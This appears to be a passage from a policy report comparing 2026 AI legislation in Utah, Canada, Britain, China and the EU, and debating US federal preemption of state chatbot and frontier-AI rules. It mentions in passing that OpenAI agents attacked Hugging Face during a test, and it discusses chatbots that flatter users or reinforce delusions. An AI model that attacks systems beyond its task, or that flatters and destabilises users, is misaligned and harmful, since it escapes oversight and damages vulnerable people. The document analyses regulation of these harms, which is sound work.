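### Utah's two plans

Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah kept the American definition of catastrophic risk and added a separate definition of child safety risk. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the version that Fiefia proposed on 28 January, defined this as the risk that a chatbot would behave towards even one child in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

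The word "recklessly" avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what a chatbot intends. A person who kept discussing suicide methods with a child who had already mentioned wanting to die would be ignoring an obvious danger, whatever his aim, and a regulator could hold the chatbot's replies to the same standard. The bill expressly included self-harm in its definition of child safety risk but not in its definition of a reportable incident. A company might have used the omission to argue that it didn't have to report a suicide, though a death that a chatbot recklessly caused would seem to qualify anyway.

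Most of the same rules would have applied to both plans. In each, a large developer would have had to describe in detail how it assessed the risk, reduced it, used outside evaluators and responded to incidents. It would have had to follow both plans and publish summaries of its assessments before releasing a new model. The same office would have received reports of both kinds of incident within 15 days, and the same fines would have applied, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

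Fiefia's bill also partly addressed the objection that compute is a poor test for psychological harm. Its child safety rules applied only to large developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but a developer's child protection plan had to cover whatever foundation model its chatbot used, so it could not have escaped the rules by giving children a much smaller model. A specialist companion app would still have been exempt, even if it used a frontier developer's model, because the rules covered only chatbots that these large developers operated themselves.

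Adding children's safety did not make the rules on catastrophe weaker than California's, and in some respects they were stronger. When nobody was hurt, developers would still have had to report stolen model weights, and a loss of control if it showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. This is some evidence that a broader law need not be weaker.

The bill was still narrow on societal harms. It did not protect adults from delusion or dependence. The injury or distress also had to be the child's own, so the bill would not clearly have covered a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to attack other people. The 24-hour deadline for urgent reports applied only to critical safety incidents, so a company that learned a child was in immediate danger would have had no duty to report the danger faster.

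HB 286 began with good political prospects. It won unanimous support in committee, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* claims that 90% of the state's voters supported it, though the figure comes from an announcement of the bill and may have depended on how a pollster described the bill. The state's parent-teacher association also supported it because of how much children use chatbots, according to the association's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

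On 12 February the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) told Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican leader of the Utah Senate, that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill* (2026) calls this the first known case of the White House directly pressing a Republican-led state legislature to stop an AI law. The last recorded action on the bill was on 6 March, and KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes its failure to federal pressure.

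The child protection plan probably did not cause the bill's defeat. Model Republic (2026), a newsletter that supported the bill, points out that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had said publicly that he would not push back on child safety rules. The administration more likely objected to any state regulation of frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) argued that the bill was modest because it created no new agency and gave private individuals no right to sue, but the administration did not change its position.

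Combining the two subjects therefore put the child protection plan at risk, even if it was popular. When the White House opposed the rules on frontier models, Utah lost the rules on children too. In California, Newsom signed the frontier law and the companion chatbot law separately, so the defeat of one would not have stopped the other. But Fiefia's combined bill may also have won over parents' groups that would have taken little interest in biological weapons. We can't tell from one failed bill which effect was larger.

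### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) says the bill covers chatbots because they interact "directly and persistently" with users and sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour. The bill would also regulate social media, banning accounts for children under 16 on services without adequate safeguards. Sookman (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-34*, describes the bill as a synthesis of several international regulatory trends.

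Chatbot companies would have a "duty to act responsibly" with three main parts, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, reduce the risk that it behaves harmfully, and be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis. A separate duty to protect children suggests that this one is meant for adults too. If so, it would protect adults more than California's chatbot laws do.

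Distinguishing content from behaviour is useful because a rule on content might cover instructions for self-harm, while a rule on behaviour could cover a pattern across many conversations. The reach of a behaviour rule would depend on which behaviours the law named and how the regulator interpreted them.

The bill's rule on thresholds addresses part of what went wrong before Tumbler Ridge, when OpenAI decided not to call the police. As Digital Watch describes it, the rule would require a company to disclose its threshold for reporting a crisis, but not to report one. Disclosure would let the public and the police criticise a threshold before an attack instead of afterwards. It might also help a dangerous user work out what to avoid writing.

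Companies would have to publish a digital safety plan and submit it to a new Digital Safety Commission, according to the law firm Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*. The plan resembles the safety frameworks in American frontier laws, but the commission would have stronger powers than California's officials, including the power to audit, inspect and issue compliance orders.

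Bill C-34 doesn't seem to address catastrophic risk systematically. Its duties apply to services that people use, not to models, and the official summaries don't mention tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A chatbot that gave a user instructions for a weapon might breach the rule on harmful content, depending on how the law defined such content. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and no member of the public was using them. Canada would still need another law, or voluntary promises, to cover such an accident.

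Even the rules on chatbots are unfinished, because the commission would settle many of the details in regulations. The law firm Torys (2026) expects a "long runway", because the government must first appoint the commission's members, and the commission must then publish each draft regulation for comment. The bill was at first reading in June, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026), with Parliament due back from its summer break on 21 September. Leaving the details until later makes it easier to adapt the rules as chatbots change, but legislators will vote without knowing exactly what companies will have to do.

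Two advocates of AI safety welcomed the bill as a first step but wanted more. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said the government would have to go further on sycophancy. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on how the details were worked out. If the final law allowed it, the commission could address part of Leyton-Brown's criticism by treating persistent flattery as harmful behaviour. A list that names excessive flattery, like the one in Adam's Law, would be more certain.

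### The British proposal for one AI bill

Britain has no frontier AI law. AI developers let the AI Security Institute test their models voluntarily, while a mixture of older laws covers most other harms. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI bill and a single regulator. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, claimed that nowhere in the world had a "fit for purpose" approach to AI.

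The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes stricter duties for riskier systems. Parliament would ban some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques, and require companies to get approval before using AI in other ways that pose a high risk to human rights. Everyone from the developer to the company using the system would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks. The committee points out that British regulators can't currently test a system before its release or stop the release if they consider the risk unacceptable.

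The bill would also place more responsibility on developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful technology companies can pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, although those businesses may know less about the risks. American chatbot laws have a similar weakness when a small app company has to deal with flattery that a larger company's model learned in training.

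A broad bill could still barely address psychological destabilisation. The committee concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress. Its main examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places, which are serious harms but have little to do with chatbots that reinforce delusions. The committee's general scheme could cover those chatbots, and biological weapons too, but only if the drafters chose to include them. A single law can leave as many gaps as several separate ones if its drafters consider only some harms.

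The committee can recommend a bill but can't make the government introduce one. It says the government has so far focused on economic growth, while taking important steps against some risks, especially to national security. That is close to the American division, except that the British arrangements for severe risks are voluntary.

The Online Safety Act of 2023 fills only part of the gap. As originally passed, it mainly regulates search engines and services where users can see what other users post. It may cover a chatbot that searches the web or lets people share the characters they create, but it may not cover private conversations with a chatbot that does neither, even though its definition of harm includes psychological harm. Parliament wrote the Act mainly with social media in mind, while the most worrying chatbot conversations usually involve only one person.

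### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect in July 2026. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required companies to watch for signs of dependence and distress, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide. The draft covered adults as well as children, so it went further than any of the American chatbot laws.

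They would also have required companies to monitor users' emotional lives closely. A system that detects dependence has to analyse what people confide to it, and a company in China may have little power to refuse if the authorities ask for that information. A detection rule could therefore be more dangerous there than in a country with stronger limits on surveillance.

China regulates human-like chatbots through binding rules on interaction services, but it deals with severe risks mainly in other documents. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses both kinds of harm, including weapons, loss of control and addiction to human-like chatbots, but it is only guidance.

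*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, offers a reason for treating the two kinds of harm differently. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and from universities in China and abroad. The report does not represent any government's position. It sorts frontier risks into five areas, including misuse, damage to social cognition, and catastrophe. It recommends fast containment for harms that spread quickly, long-term monitoring for harms that build up gradually, and tests and thresholds before release for harms that may be irreversible.

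A single law could implement these recommendations. It could require tests for biological weapons before release and long-term studies of dependence afterwards, with a different procedure and timetable for each, because a single procedure for both would work badly.

### What breadth gained and cost

The table compares the four attempts to cover both kinds of harm in one law. China is not included because its binding rules on chatbots are separate from its guidance on severe risks.

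| | Status | Catastrophic risk | Adults in mental crisis | Radicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Act in force; Code voluntary | Companies must assess it | Companies must consider the risk and report serious cases | Companies must consider radicalising content |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in 2026 | Public safety plan | Not covered | Not clearly covered |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | At first reading in June 2026 | No systematic duties | Duty to reduce harmful behaviour | Depends on the definition of harmful content |
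| British committee's proposal | Recommendation | Possible, but not its focus | Possible, but not its focus | Possible, but not its focus |

The EU's experience weakens the claim that a law naming both kinds of harm would be unworkable. Several of the leading American developers have agreed to the EU's Code, which covers both weapons and mental health, and they would have to report even a single death linked to a chatbot. A similar American rule would require much of the same reporting system, so complying with it would add fairly little cost.

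But the EU made its list workable partly by leaving the difficult decisions to companies. A developer has to test for biological weapons risks, but it can consider the risk of delusions and then set it aside. Companies have a commercial reason to set it aside, because finding that flattery is a systemic risk could oblige them to make a popular product less agreeable. The broad list also gives the AI Office more to supervise. Unless the Commission hires more staff, officials who review questionable mental health assessments will have less time for cyber assessments.

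Incident reporting seems easier to broaden than risk assessment. A company can report a death without first deciding whether suicides are a systemic risk, and officials can start collecting evidence before anyone agrees on how much flattery is safe. American legislators could add such a rule to a frontier law or a chatbot law without adopting the rest of the EU's system. But according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

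The model reports that companies send to the AI Office will show how much the EU's broad definition changes in practice. If most developers conclude that risks to mental health are not systemic, the Code will have added paperwork but few new safeguards. If some set limits for delusion and test against them, other legislators will have a working example to copy. The AI Office can already check this, but outsiders have to rely on whatever summaries the companies publish.

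## Whether a federal law would block state rules on societal harms

A federal law could stop a state from copying the EU's rule on reporting chatbot deaths. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption, and Congress can also ban states from regulating a whole subject. The FRONTIER Act, the Great American AI Act draft that preceded it and Anthropic's AEGIS draft all contain such a ban. Lori Trahan and Anthropic say they want to leave child safety and consumer protection to the states, but whether their texts do so depends on the wording of each ban.

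### Rules on development and rules on use

Rules on development govern how a company trains and tests a model before release, while rules on use govern what happens once people have the product. Federal proposals typically ban some state rules on developers, then add savings clauses, which list powers that states keep.

The line is hard to draw when the same company trains a model and runs the product built on it. OpenAI does both, so a state rule against flattery in ChatGPT's replies might force it to retrain a model.

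The table shows the likely result for two hypothetical state laws that protect both adults and children, including under the changes to the FRONTIER Act that Trahan announced in November. A suicide-protocol law requires every company that offers a chatbot to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. A delusion-test law requires developers to measure, before releasing a new model, how often it reinforces delusions.

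| Preemption clause | Suicide-protocol law | Delusion-test law |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Survives | Probably survives |
| Great American AI Act draft | Survives | Blocked for three years |
| Anthropic's draft, as described | Probably survives | Unclear |
| Trahan's revision, as summarised | Survives | Probably survives |

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, states may not adopt or enforce "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits concerning catastrophic risk, or incident reporting. The ban has no end date. It also protects more companies than the act regulates, because it defines a "developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. The term excludes only companies that do nothing but deploy models.

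The sponsors aimed this clause at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But those three laws would survive if "new" meant "passed after the FRONTIER Act". The sponsors evidently mean any duty beyond those in the federal act, and the ban on enforcing state laws as well as adopting them supports their reading.

Neither hypothetical law falls within the three areas. A state could even require developers to publish the results of the delusion test or to hire outsiders to run it, since section 9 bars those duties only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

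A company might still challenge the delusion test by pointing to the savings clauses. These preserve general laws that don't target AI developers, rules on use and deployment, protections for minors, and rules on a state government's own use of AI. The clause on use and deployment applies only if the state does not put obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A delusion test does impose such an obligation, so this clause would not protect it. But a state law needs an exemption only if the ban applies to it. The company would have to persuade a court that the condition shows an intent to keep states out of model testing altogether, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that names three specific areas.

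The clause on minors has no such condition. It would protect a delusion test written only for children, and probably the pre-release risk assessments in California's Adam's Law. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill. If he does, the federal law would block its public safety plan but probably not its child protection plan.

The most serious problem is in the definition of incident reporting. It begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and includes "material failure of a safety mitigation", without requiring any link to catastrophe. If a state ordered developers to report every adult suicide that their chatbots encouraged, a company could argue that such a death resulted from a failed safety mitigation, so the state has no power to demand the report. The state could reply that the definition goes on to "other events" that bear on catastrophic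 harm, which suggests that the whole provision is about catastrophe. If the company won, no state could require these reports, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't either. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "catastrophic" to the definition.

Ordinary lawsuits should survive under the clause on generally applicable law. The Institute for Law & AI finds very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption, except that the law must not single out AI. A claim for damages over a defective product easily meets that requirement.

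It is less clear whether the federal law would block court orders, such as the injunction Florida wants against OpenAI. Section 9 bans "orders" as well as statutes. If a judge required OpenAI to get independent approval concerning catastrophic risk before developing a model, the company could argue that the order targeted an AI developer and imposed an outside audit. Florida could argue that it was only enforcing a law that applies to everyone.

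### The three-year ban in the earlier draft

The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws based on the stage of AI development or use they regulate, not the type of risk they address. Section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over anything that happens at or after deployment, Hendrix reports. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists civil rights, labour protections, copyright and consumer privacy among the powers states would keep.

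The suicide protocol would not have been blocked, because it applies to chatbots already in use. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, likewise concludes that laws on companion chatbots would have been unaffected. The delusion test would have been blocked, because it sets requirements for developers before release.

A state might have tried to save the test by rewriting it as a rule on deployment that barred companies from offering residents a chatbot unless someone had tested the underlying model. A court would then have had to decide whether the law's form or its effect mattered more. Trahan's office took a broad view of what counts as development. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office expected the ban to reach a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking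 AI content. On that view, a compulsory test before release would almost certainly count as development too.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte then spent seven weeks collecting feedback and narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release republished by Capitol Releases. California's training-data law would probably survive the newer text, which covers training disclosures only when they relate to catastrophic risk. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, so a state would not regain power it lost under section 9 when three years had passed.

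### Anthropic's draft

According to Baker Botts, the AEGIS draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These are roughly the three areas the FRONTIER Act covers, but it is unclear from the firm's summary whether they concern only catastrophic risk. If they do, both hypothetical laws should remain in force. Otherwise, a state law requiring the delusion test could be overridden if it also required outside testers or publication of the results.

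In a statement quoted by thezvi, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic said the draft lets states protect children and whistleblowers, preserves liability under state common law, and favours the states where it is ambiguous. He did not mention protections for adult users. Anthropic plans to revise the clause to make clearer that states can set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

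In comments that thezvi also quotes, Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the draft would take away state courts' general powers to order defendants to stop dangerous conduct. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want courts to halt further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, the draft could prevent such an order where it rested on the danger of a catastrophe, even though the states rely on consumer protection law. Defendants might still be liable for damages, but only after the harm had occurred. The FRONTIER Act is less restrictive here. It makes emergency orders the only way to stop a model for imminent catastrophic risk, but that rule applies only to federal officials.

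### The case for one national standard

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants a harmonised standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. According to Keith, he pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. This is a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve it, because its savings clause leaves age verification to the states.

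CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Even if those assumptions were right, the estimate covers state AI laws in general, so preempting only those on catastrophic risk would save much less.

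The argument for uniform rules is stronger for developing models than for using them. A company can fairly easily show a different crisis message in each state, but it can't sensibly train 50 versions of a frontier model. It would train one model to satisfy the strictest state, whose legislators would then set the rule for the whole country. So far this has caused little conflict, because the three state frontier laws are similar.

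The White House wants broader preemption than the FRONTIER Act provides. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that its March 2026 legislative framework asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" or work against American dominance in AI. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. The administration's national standard would therefore replace state rules with much lighter federal ones, whereas Trahan and Obernolte would replace them with audits and emergency powers.

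President Trump has also tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order cannot repeal a statute, but federal pressure can still change what states do. In April, the task force joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts as a task force victory. In May, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

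The order exempts child safety measures from its preemption plans. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that, for this reason, states increasingly see rules on companion chatbots as a safer option. The exemption also gives states a reason to leave adults out of their chatbot laws, although adults already have the least protection against delusion and dependence.

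### The case for state freedom

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. He also objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The history of chatbot regulation supports this objection. Adam's Law came about 17 months after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A three-year freeze on development rules that began just before the update would have lasted until 2028.

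In June 2026 Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze in the draft Great American AI Act, warning that the industry would "weaponize" it in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. A company can benefit from such a case without winning it. If a judge suspends a state law for two years while the parties argue over the meaning of "development", users go without the law's protection during that time.

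Safety groups also objected to the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its "sweeping" preemption would make it do more harm than good. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went further, claiming that the draft traded away child safety and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). That overstates the problem, because the draft left in place state rules on how AI is used and put new duties on developers.

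Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Trahan's November summary moves in this direction by proposing "floor preemption", in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. A state rule on reporting adult suicides should therefore survive, since it would add a protection that the federal bill lacks.

A federal floor creates disputes over which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours but only when someone has died, while federal law allows 72 hours but also covers stolen model weights. The state law has a stricter deadline but a narrower scope. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and the two methods might give different answers.

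### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other bills containing most of the original package cleared the House Science Committee in July. On 17 September Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the bills could then be combined into one, ready for a floor vote in December.

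Neither the hearing nor a floor vote on a combined package appears to have taken place by early December. Lau and colleagues mention neither in their 1 December account of the bill. They describe Trahan's rewrite, which would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

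Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They could pass a bill with floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws stand, in the House on their own. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to win over at least four Republicans there. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Cimino said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. For those members, floor preemption may remove the main reason to vote for the bill.
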